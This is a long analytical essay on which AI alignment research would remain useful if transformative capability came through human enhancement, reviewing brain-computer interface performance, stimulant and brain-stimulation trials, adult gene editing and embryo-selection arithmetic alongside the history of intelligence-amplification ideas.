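# Which alignment research stays useful if capability grows through human enhancement

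## What would it mean for capability to come through people?

Alignment is the problem of getting a capable agent to pursue aims that the people affected by it can accept. The research field of that name grew up around AI. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes the problem as making AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. Most of the field's methods also rest on the assumption that the powerful new mind will be software, which researchers rarely need to spell out.

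Developers can copy an AI system before changing it, run the copy through thousands of tests, read every number inside it, retrain it if it misbehaves, and delete it if retraining fails. They can do almost none of this with a person. Nobody can copy a brain or restore an earlier version of it, recordings capture only a small part of its activity, and retraining an adult by force would be a crime.

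Voudouris and colleagues point out that social norms and institutions do not constrain AI systems. These constraints do work on people, at least those of ordinary ability, who can lose a job or go to prison. It is much less clear that they would work on someone far more able than the police, judges and colleagues who enforce them. A person joined to software fits neither case neatly, because engineers can copy and inspect the software but not the person, and the pair may do things that neither would do alone.

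Human enhancement raises these problems only if it produces transformative capability, meaning problem-solving ability great enough to change science, the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Smaller gains, such as those a student gets from taking a stimulant before an exam, are not a concern for alignment research.

### Three routes

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. For example, surgeons can implant electrodes in a man who can no longer speak because of advanced motor neuron disease, and a decoder can then put the words he is trying to say on a screen. A decoder is software, usually a trained model, that turns recorded brain signals into text, movement or commands. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website,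 covers such systems as well as devices that adjust their stimulation of the brain as its state changes. Its author expects this to be among the most transformative uses of AI within a decade, but discusses only supervised medical use, not speculative enhancement. Restoring a man's speech returns him to an ability he had before, and BCIs become a route to transformative capability only if they take healthy people well beyond their existing abilities.

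Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's own mental ability through drugs, brain stimulation, embryo selection or gene editing. In embryo selection, a couple at a fertility clinic might have eight embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and computes a score that loosely predicts how the child would do on intelligence tests, and the couple choose the embryo with the highest score. It then takes about twenty-five years to find out what the child can do for science, and she carries no device that an engineer could examine. Drugs and brain stimulation act on adults and take effect much sooner.

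In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system do one task together, and the result depends on both. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an imagined architect who works with a computer he calls his "clerk". He sketches an excavation in a hillside, then floors and walls, and the computer redraws the scene on a display. When he worries about glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In today's version, the clerk is a language model that also proposes building designs.

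These routes overlap. The man with the speech implant already depends on a trained model, and the child from the clinic will grow up using AI like everyone else. Each route's label refers to the source of the extra ability: a new channel into or out of the brain, a better brain, or a partner outside it. An enhanced person is anyone whom one of these routes has made much more capable than they would otherwise have been.

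### The idea up to 2014

The hope of gaining capability through people is older than alignment research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly". He had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He therefore proposed that machines do the clerical work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

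That division of labour assumes that the partnership is aligned, and Licklider seems to have partly noticed this. He wrote that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years". He also conceded that machines alone would probably outdo the brain eventually, so the symbiosis would be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be capable of serious military thinking in about 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

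Engelbart treated a trained person and their tools, language and working methods as a single system to study and improve. He doubted that native intelligence was what held most people back. His research strategy was to take the quickest gains first, then use the added effectiveness to achieve the next ones. He was proposing a feedback loop like the one that later worried people about AI, but slower and with people inside it. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described a machine clever enough to design better machines and predicted an "intelligence explosion".

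In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described four ways to reach intelligence beyond the human: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He observed that people who talk about superhuman minds usually have an AI project in mind. He called the contrasting approach, through people, "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely easier, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved."

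Vinge had also hoped that enhancing humans would be safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, creates "a rather sinister elite". He credited that remark to an informal reviewer in the symposium paper, but made it as his own in the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993). He also wrote that humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, so a creature built from scratch might turn out much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

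Twenty years later, people working on AI risk took up the subject. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how intelligence amplification would affect "friendly AI", the institute's term for an AI that is safe by design. He was not sure it would help, since it might also speed up dangerous AI, and he doubted that philosophical skill keeps rising with IQ at the highest levels.

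The standard treatment of the alternatives is chapter 2 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which covers biological enhancement, BCIs and better-organised networks of people alongside AI and whole brain emulation. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom thought that genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, but that BCIs were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. He saw even the genetic route as a stage on the way to machine intelligence. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he argued that machine hardware has far higher limits than any biological cortex, and that smarter people would only develop machine intelligence sooner. He still preferred enhancement to come first, because more competent people would then oversee the change.

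### What a BCI might do for alignment

Writers who connect BCIs with alignment often have quite different ideas in mind. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (Long, 2021) sorts these ideas into enhancement, merging and alignment aid. Long adapted this division from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

With enhancement, the device helps alignment indirectly by making people smarter, including alignment researchers. Alignment aid uses brain recordings to improve alignment techniques rather than the researchers, for instance by giving an AI in training a richer approval signal than yes or no. Long expects enhancement and merging to require devices that both read from and write to the brain, as well as breakthroughs in materials and implant surgery. Alignment aid requires only reading, and existing non-invasive equipment might be enough, though he doesn't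 claim to know what resolution it would need.

Merging is harder to define. In a 2016 interview that Long quotes, Elon Musk reasoned that if anyone who wanted to could merge with AI, there would be no evil machine dictator to fear, "because we are the AI collectively". Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that two species which both want to dominate will come into conflict, so it is better to form one team. His idea of a merge ranges from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. Long finds it unclear what merging would look like and reports that the strategy is unpopular among AI safety researchers. The pseudonymous writer niplav, replying in 2023 to the forum question *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, called merging under-defined and thought it was a bad idea to give an unaligned AI access to anyone's neural state.

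The critics have the stronger argument. Musk infers that a person and an AI will want the same things because they are connected, but a connection does not guarantee that. A fast link carries information in both directions without settling who decides when they disagree. If the AI improves every few months while the brain stays the same, the person's share of the thinking will shrink. Until someone explains what else merging involves, a merged person is a BCI user working very closely with an AI, and the alignment problems of both BCI use and human-AI teams apply.

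In both enhancement and alignment aid, researchers are still trying to align an AI. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* records a two-hour session of 16 researchers and specialists, who sorted their ideas into six clusters. These include using brain recordings as a reward signal for AI, enhancing human researchers, and "cyborgism", the interleaving of human thinking with AI output. All six clusters also aim to bring AI into line with human values, and none addresses the values of the people who are enhanced.

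### Helpers, or the thing to be aligned

Could enhanced people help align AI, and do they need aligning themselves? Discussions of enhancement tend to answer only one of these questions but seem to answer both.

Most of the enthusiasm for human enhancement is about the help that smarter people could give with alignment. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, reports that the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky looks to very smart people to solve alignment. The web page *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers firmly no, but holds out hope that smarter people might still find a way out. On this view, existing alignment research stays the same, but more capable people do it.

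A companion page, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, lists what people a step or two beyond Einstein might manage: noticing when they rationalise, correcting for confirmation bias, and no longer being overconfident in unfamiliar fields. These are all gains in judgement, which don't determine the purpose a person uses them for, so someone with all of them could still use them to take over a government.

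Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A commenter on *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person" and asked whether the passage still worked. It largely does, and the condition about docility still applies. Another reader objected that even a person well beyond John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to master every field at once. That is a reason to expect a slower intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that the person would be docile.

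The two questions also depend on each other. Suppose forty enhanced mathematicians announce a method for building safe AI, with a proof that nobody else can follow. A computer can check the steps, but the rest of the world has to trust the mathematicians to have used a definition of "safe" that everyone else would accept. So a plan that relies on enhanced helpers already assumes that the helpers' aims are acceptable, or that somebody can tell when they are not.

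### The research agendas

Each main alignment agenda has a separate verdict for each route. An agenda carries over if its methods or findings would still reduce risk when capability comes by that route. Otherwise it carries over in part or loses its use. If enhanced people did nothing but help align AI, every agenda would carry over almost by definition, so the verdicts depend mostly on the harder case, where the capable agent is a person or a human-AI team.

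In preference learning, an AI system infers what a person wants from choices, ratings, behaviour or other signals. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to be corrected, overruled or switched off, and researchers look for designs that do not resist this. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it represents and computes, partly to catch a system whose answers hide its aims. Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system's work, for example by judging a debate between two systems.

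The theory of agents and values is more abstract. It covers what it means for an agent to have goals, and whether those goals survive when the agent changes itself. The central concern is value drift, a change in what an agent cares about over time or as its abilities grow.

Capability tests and rules are part of governance. Evaluators measure what a system can do, and a law or company policy requires extra safeguards once the system passes a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance. Researchers studying concentrated power examine how a small group could use superior capability to escape the checks that constrain everyone else, and what would stop it. The group could be people who control an AI, or people like Vinge's elite, whose advantage is their own intelligence.

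## How much ability could brain-computer interfaces add?

So far, surgeons have implanted BCIs almost entirely in people who have lost movement or speech, and most published results measure how much of the lost ability the implants restore, not any gain beyond normal ability.

### From electrode to sentence

Neurons signal in brief electrical pulses, or spikes. An electrode has to sit within a fraction of a millimetre of a neuron to pick up that neuron's spikes alone, so surgeons push it into the brain. An electrode resting on the brain's surface records a field signal, the summed activity of many thousands of neurons. Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery, but the skull blurs and weakens the signal.

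*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes each step from recording brain signals to producing a sentence, in a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common motor neuron disease. In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles of speech. The equipment samples each electrode 30,000 times a second. Software filters out the slow waves, counts a spike each time the voltage crosses a threshold, and measures the power of the remaining signal. This produces 512 numbers, two for each electrode, every 20 milliseconds. A neural network converts them into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English, and language models search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sentence.

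Words appear on the screen while he is still trying to speak. When he stops, the software revises the whole sentence and produces a final version in about two seconds. A synthetic voice resembling his old one can then read it out. The electrodes pick up commands to the lips, tongue and jaw, so he has to try to say the words. Decoding inner speech that a person never tries to say is a separate problem. The language models also fill gaps in the signal, so the output is partly a guess.

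Writing into the brain means passing current through an electrode, or shining light on neurons that scientists have made sensitive to it. Current makes the neurons near the electrode fire together, whatever each was doing before. In visual cortex this produces a spot of light, and in the cortex for touch it produces a tingle or a feeling of pressure. Engineers can train a decoder on thousands of recordings paired with known sentences, but they have no comparable data for writing, because nobody knows which neurons would have to fire for someone to know a new fact. Speech implants send nothing back to the brain, as the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the company CorTec, both stimulates his cortex and lets him control a computer.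 The stimulation is meant to help him recover movement and carries no message.

### What the implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants. The first, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and used to operate a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Since January 2024 he has moved a cursor by thinking about where it should go, as Vance recounts in *The Merge*. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. The implant itself remains unapproved, as Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. China's regulator had already cleared Neuracle's NEO system in March 2026 for sale to adults with spinal cord injuries in the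 neck, according to the blog Live in the Future.

Speech decoders have become much more accurate since 2023, but not much faster. The 2023 figures below come from *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* and *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, which also gives the rate for conversation between healthy speakers. The Neuralink figures come from 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report on one participant's first week.

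| Speaker and task | Words per minute | Word error rate | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| Electrodes on the surface, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| Card's participant, copying aloud | 31 | under 1% | 125,000 |
| Card's participant, copying silently | 50 | 3.5% | 125,000 |
| Card's participant, talking at home | 56 | see below | 125,000 |
| Neuralink's participant, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |
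| Healthy conversation | 160 | – | – |

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) decline to pool scores like these in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* because the tasks differ so much. Scores are much higher with a small vocabulary, for instance. One system reached 90.9 words a minute with 50 set phrases but 47.5 with 1,024 words, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

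Accuracy is also higher when the researchers choose the sentences. At home, where he said whatever he liked, Card's participant rated 53 per cent of sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13 per cent himself, and called 26 per cent mostly correct. One of the mostly correct sentences read "very decision because you will see so many jokes". Neuralink has not disclosed what kind of test produced its 5.8 per cent, so that figure is hard to compare with either of his results.

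The implant made a huge difference to him. Before the operation he managed between six and seven words a minute, through an expert interpreter or a head-controlled mouse. He has since used the implant for more than 3,800 hours at home and kept a full-time job, but he speaks at about a third of the normal rate. Typing implants are even slower. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who wrote 22 words a minute by trying to move paralysed fingers, while healthy people manage about 36 on a phone.

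Cursor control is the one case where an implant user has outdone healthy people. Researchers score it in bits per second, usually by having the user hit one target after another on a grid of N squares:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

On a 14-by-14 grid, each correct selection conveys about 7.6 bits. Card's participant scored 2.90 bits per second, or roughly one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. On a coarser grid, he did better by looking at the squares while a camera tracked his eyes.

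In October 2026 Neuralink announced a score of 11.32 (Antipov, *Рекорд мозга*, 2026). Able-bodied people using a mouse typically score 8 to 10 (Tesla North, *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, 2026). Neuralink had trained its decoder on 50,000 hours of brain signals, according to Jin's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026).

A paralysed person with an implant can now point faster than most healthy people. A healthy person who did equally well with the same implant would improve at pointing by between 13 and 42 per cent, but pointing speed doesn't limit most work. None of the implant results above comes from a healthy volunteer, and none shows anyone reasoning, learning or remembering better than normal.

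The trend doesn't suggest that this will change soon. The best of three participants in a 2017 study scored 3.7 bits per second, so the record has roughly tripled in nine years. In 2024, Musk predicted that implants would soon beat the existing record "by orders of magnitude" (Popular Science, *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*).

Neuralink's rivals make different trade-offs. Synchron threads its sensor through a blood vessel, which avoids open brain surgery but records from fewer neurons. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, is researching molecules and ultrasound to replace electrodes. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant, a Michigan woman in her 60s, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

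Paradromics' earlier announcement, *Think Fast*, reported more than 200 bits per second for the same device. The company measured this by playing tones to sheep and using activity in their auditory cortex to identify the tones. The result shows how much information the hardware can carry, but a person would have to produce 200 bits' worth of choices every second to use that capacity.

### Is the link to the computer too slow?

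Musk's case for merging with AI rests on bandwidth, as Tim Urban explains at length in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), on the blog Wait But Why. Musk argues that a person with a phone is already a kind of cyborg, but the connection between the two is very poor. People take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly with their thumbs. To share an idea, a speaker has to compress it into words that the listener then unpacks, and much is lost in the process. In his view, a fast enough implant would remove that step and let a person use an AI as one more layer of their own mind. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that the AI then "wouldn't be 'other'".

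Bostrom had answered much of this three years earlier in *Superintelligence*. In healthy people, the retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large area of cortex is devoted to interpreting them. People can read facts from the internet on a screen without needing a brain implant. Sending the brain more data would not make people think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved.

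He also doubted that one brain could send its ideas directly to another. Computers can swap files because they share formats, whereas each brain develops its own way of representing a concept. Something would have to translate between the two brains, and language already does that. Direct transmission seems to me the weakest part of Musk's picture, since an idea may not exist in a form that can be sent until its owner has put it into words.

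Musk's complaint was about output, so he could reply that the retina is irrelevant. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates the output of a fast typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, by Claude Shannon's estimate, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second.

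Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks that finger speed doesn't limit. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, taking in roughly 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he use a telephone instead of a brain-computer interface.

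By the same conversion, Neuralink's speech participant produces about 6 bits per second and a healthy talker about 13. The cursor record of 11.32 bits per second is also close to Zheng and Meister's figure, although selecting random targets on a grid is a different kind of test.

*The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, 2025) argues that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain controls, such as the constant small corrections that keep a walking person upright. That is probably right about the brain as a whole, but it gives little support to Musk's argument, because nobody needs to send their balance corrections to an AI. His argument would be stronger if a device could pick up useful things that people never deliberately express, such as brief doubt while reading a plan.

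Even a much faster channel helps only during the time that people spend using it. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the equivalent point about computers in 1967. If a fraction p of a task's time goes on one step, and that step becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an engineer needs ten hours for a design and spends two of them moving information in and out of her head by typing, sketching and looking at the screen. An infinitely fast interface would cut the job to eight hours, so she would work 1.25 times as fast. With an interface three times as fast as her hands and eyes, she would work only 1.15 times as fast.

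The 20 per cent figure is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 50 per cent, the limit is a factor of two. At Licklider's 85 per cent, it would be almost seven, but ordinary computers have since taken over most of that clerical work. People who direct AI systems all day may spend well over 20 per cent of their time reading output and writing instructions. But much of that time is still spent thinking, because understanding a page takes longer than seeing it.

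### Memory, linked brains and writing into cortex

The limit from Amdahl's law holds only if the other eight hours stay the same. An implant could exceed that limit by improving what happens in those hours, for instance by adding memory.

The evidence on memory comes from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded from the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, while patients memorised pictures. They built a model of each patient's firing patterns during successful trials and then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. Scores on the memory tests rose by 35 to 37 per cent.

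A follow-up by Brent Roeder and colleagues (2024) in 14 patients had less impressive results. They tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of picture, and stimulation made a significant difference in only about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and picture type. Improvements outnumbered declines by just under two to one.

The effect of brain stimulation on memory seems to depend heavily on timing and location. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only when a decoder predicted that a patient would fail to store a word, and recall improved by 15 per cent in 25 patients. When Joshua Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal region without such a trigger, memory got worse.

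All of these trials slightly improved patients' memory of their own experiences over minutes or days, but none added a store of knowledge that patients could draw on as if remembering it. A phone already holds far more than anyone could memorise, so an implanted store would be worth the operation only if it were better integrated with thinking than a search engine is.

Brain-to-brain links exist only in a very simple form. In *BrainNet* (2019), Linxing Jiang and colleagues had groups of three people play a game like Tetris. Two of them could see the whole screen and decided whether the falling block should turn. Scalp electrodes picked up each decision, and a magnetic pulse to the third player's visual cortex produced a flash of light for "yes". The third player, who could not see where the block had to fit, chose correctly 81 per cent of the time. Each message carried only one bit and took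 longer than saying it aloud would have.

Writing information into the cortex could in principle do more than either. Michael Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) traced letters on the visual cortex of blind people by switching on electrodes in sequence, and participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. This again restores a lost sense, and it is far slower than reading with healthy eyes.

More electrodes would allow a richer signal, but each one inserted into the brain displaces tissue. Neuralink and Science Corporation have both tried to get around this by laying living neurons on the cortex and letting them grow connections into it. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) gives the results so far, all in mice. Three of seven mice learned to use signals that Neuralink's researchers sent through the graft with light. In Science's experiment, five of nine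 learned to report when the grafted cells were switched on. Max Hodak, Science's founder, hopes to test such a device in a person within 16 months. Detecting a signal is still very far from receiving an idea. Yang and colleagues describe a prospective five-step path that begins with commands and language and ends with two-way "cognitive exchange", and today's speech implants are on the second step.

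The most ambitious near-term forecast comes from Conduit, a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text with a headband and no surgery. Bashkansky, who left OpenAI in July 2026 to join it as a researcher, expects people to talk to their AIs mainly by thought within a couple of years. By 2030 the headband would send encoded thoughts, including mental images, straight to an AI. By 2035 devices would also write to the brain, and people would think faster even with the AI switched off.

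Bashkansky's evidence is a scaling trend in which the match between the model's predictions and what people wrote improves linearly with the logarithm of the hours of training data. Each further improvement of the same size therefore requires multiplying the data by the same factor, and the trend does not show when the predictions become good enough to rely on. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) reports that older non-invasive recordings of imagined and spoken phrases gave much poorer results than implants.

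Suppose the forecast for 2027 comes true anyway. In Bashkansky's example, a researcher looks at some plots for ten seconds, and the headband's software produces a 22-word request to relabel them. That is 132 words a minute, slower than speaking. The researcher gains by not having to compose the request, because a language model infers it from a vague reaction and the context, and an AI agent then redraws the plots. Nearly all the added ability in this example comes from the two AI systems, and the headband mainly makes them more convenient to use.

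## How far can drugs, stimulation and genetics raise intelligence?

Cognitive enhancement is meant to improve reasoning, not to provide a faster link to a computer. Researchers have tested drugs and brain stimulation on thousands of healthy adults and found small gains on some tests. Genetic methods could in principle produce far larger gains, but mostly in future generations.

### Pills and currents

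Researchers compare treatments by effect size, which is the difference between the average scores with treatment and with placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.2 on an IQ test would be a gain of 3 points.

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of the short-term effects of three stimulants on healthy people who had slept normally. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials in which one group practised mental tasks and received a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, while a control group did the same practice with sham stimulation.

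| Treatment | Studies | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 24 | 0.21 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | no effect |
| Current plus training, all memory tests | 23 | 0.19 |
| Current plus training, practised tasks | 9 | 0.42 |
| Current plus training, unpractised tasks | 19 | 0.13 (not significant) |

Methylphenidate improved recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42) the most. Roberts and colleagues examined eight abilities, but general reasoning was not one of them, so the drug's overall effect of 0.21 standard deviations can't be read as a gain of three IQ points. They also concluded that users think more highly of these drugs than the evidence justifies.

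For stimulation, results on unpractised tasks matter most, because someone who only gets better at the memory game they trained on has not become more intelligent. The evidence for and against an effect on unpractised tasks is weak. Wang and colleagues could not show that the effects on practised and unpractised tasks differ, and they rated only one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias.

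Results for alternating current are similar. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found small benefits across 56 studies with 1,797 participants, but 48 of those studies gave people only one session. Aiming the stimulation more precisely may not help much. In *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation*, differences in where the current flowed explained at most 2.5 to 4 per cent of the variation in results.

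*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested stimulants on a task closer to real work. Forty people were given the knapsack problem, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The number of combinations grows so fast as items are added that people need a systematic approach. Each participant came in four times, at least a week apart, and took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo without knowing which.

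With the drugs, participants found the best combination about as often as with the placebo, but their knapsacks were worth slightly less on average, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. They also moved more items in and out, and each move added less value. Their first full knapsacks were more random, which suggests they had become less systematic.

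People who made above-average use of their moves with the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. That is discouraging, because science depends heavily on people who already solve hard problems well. We can't tell from one puzzle and a single dose what a drug would do over a career, but the trial doesn't support the hope that stimulants would make the best researchers better.

### Why simple treatments may do so little

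Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes as tsvibt, offers a general explanation, which he calls Algernon's law, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). If evolution could have made some change to the human brain but did not, the change probably either has no effect on survival and reproduction or harms them. If a pill could make everyone cleverer with no downside, a genetic mutation could probably have produced the same effect long ago.

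There are ways around the law. Natural selection favoured brains that need little food, but that hardly matters to people who have plenty. Brains also evolved without metal parts or electrical devices, which people can now add. Finally, natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and people may willingly have fewer in exchange for intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen wants methods that would produce many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, because he thinks safe AI depends on solving philosophical problems too hard for anyone now alive. By chance, about one person in a trillion would reach that level. He dismisses cognitive drugs, brain training and brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce" for this purpose. He says he made up the numbers in his summary table, so his survey is more useful for the obstacles it lists than for its estimates.

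Those obstacles are severe for nearly every adult method. Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons, but nobody knows how to grow good ones or get them to connect usefully. Signalling molecules might restore a childlike capacity to learn, but the adult brain may already have lost the long-range connections this requires. Electrodes might link distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains. Benson-Tilsen guesses that linking regions would take more than a million connections to make a major difference. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

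*FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that it is hard to find good reason to believe any given method raises general intelligence at all. Anyone who had such a reason could probably develop the method into a strong one, so starting with a modest method and improving it may be less practical than it sounds.

### Editing an adult brain

Among the methods for adults, gene editing comes with the most ambitious claims. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a reading list on the If Anyone Builds It website, includes a 2023 analysis in which Denecke and Korpan argue that adults might significantly raise their intelligence by editing the genes in their brain cells. An editor such as CRISPR uses a guide molecule to find a matching short stretch of DNA, which it then cuts or rewrites. A virus or a fatty particle would carry the editor into brain cells, where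 it would switch many genetic variants to the versions that are more common in people with high IQs.

In adults, the gene-editing carrier must first enter the brain and reach enough of its roughly 86 billion neurons. Neurons rarely divide, so an edit in one does not spread to others. An early embryo, by contrast, is a single cell whose DNA is copied into the whole body. A commenter in *What does LessWrong EA think of human intelligence* considers adult editing extremely unpromising for this reason.

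Gene editors also damage DNA. If an editor made one harmful mistake in every 10,000 edits and each cell needed 200 edits, about 2 per cent of the cells would carry a mistake, or some 1.7 billion neurons. A laboratory can read an edited embryo's DNA and discard the embryo if something has gone wrong, but it cannot check every cell in an adult's brain.

Geneticists estimate a variant's effect from people who have carried it since conception. Even perfect edits to an adult's brain may have a smaller effect, because some of the genes involved act mainly while the brain is forming. Benson-Tilsen therefore puts the optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would far exceed the effect of any drug, but the figure is a guess, and nobody has shown that editing an adult's brain raises intelligence at all.

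### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection requires no change to anyone's DNA. Geneticists call the score that ranks the embryos a polygenic score. Studies of hundreds of thousands of people have estimated how strongly each common variant goes with higher or lower test results, and the score adds up these small effects. A couple's expected gain from picking the highest-scoring embryo, compared with picking at random, is

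expected gain = i(n) × r × σ

Here n is the number of embryos, r is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, and σ is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. i(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

On average, the best of n embryos scores i(n) standard deviations above the family's mean. Because the score predicts IQ imperfectly, each standard deviation of score predicts only r standard deviations of IQ, and multiplying by σ converts this to IQ points. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, σ is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points.

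Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, calculated how much selection would raise IQ if the genetic score were perfect. They took the genetic part of the spread among siblings to be 7.5 points, so r is 7.5 ÷ 10.6, or 0.71. Even with a perfect score, r is below 1 because IQ also depends on upbringing, illness and luck. With ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54 and the gain is about 11.5 points.

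*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a real score instead. It explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ among young Greek men, which makes r about 0.21. A typical cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) yields five testable embryos, so the formula gives 1.16 × 0.21 × 10.6, or 2.6 points. The paper's own estimate was about 2.5.

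The table gives the formula's results for both cases and for a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation. Benson-Tilsen cites a published score that explains slightly more.

| Embryos | i(n) | Gain, 4.3% score | Gain, 12% score | Gain, perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
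| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, so most of the argument is about r. The 12 per cent column is probably too generous. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that a score can predict well among unrelated people partly by reflecting their ancestry, or the genes of parents who also shaped their home environment. Siblings share ancestry and parents, so this information doesn't help choose between them. Scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry.

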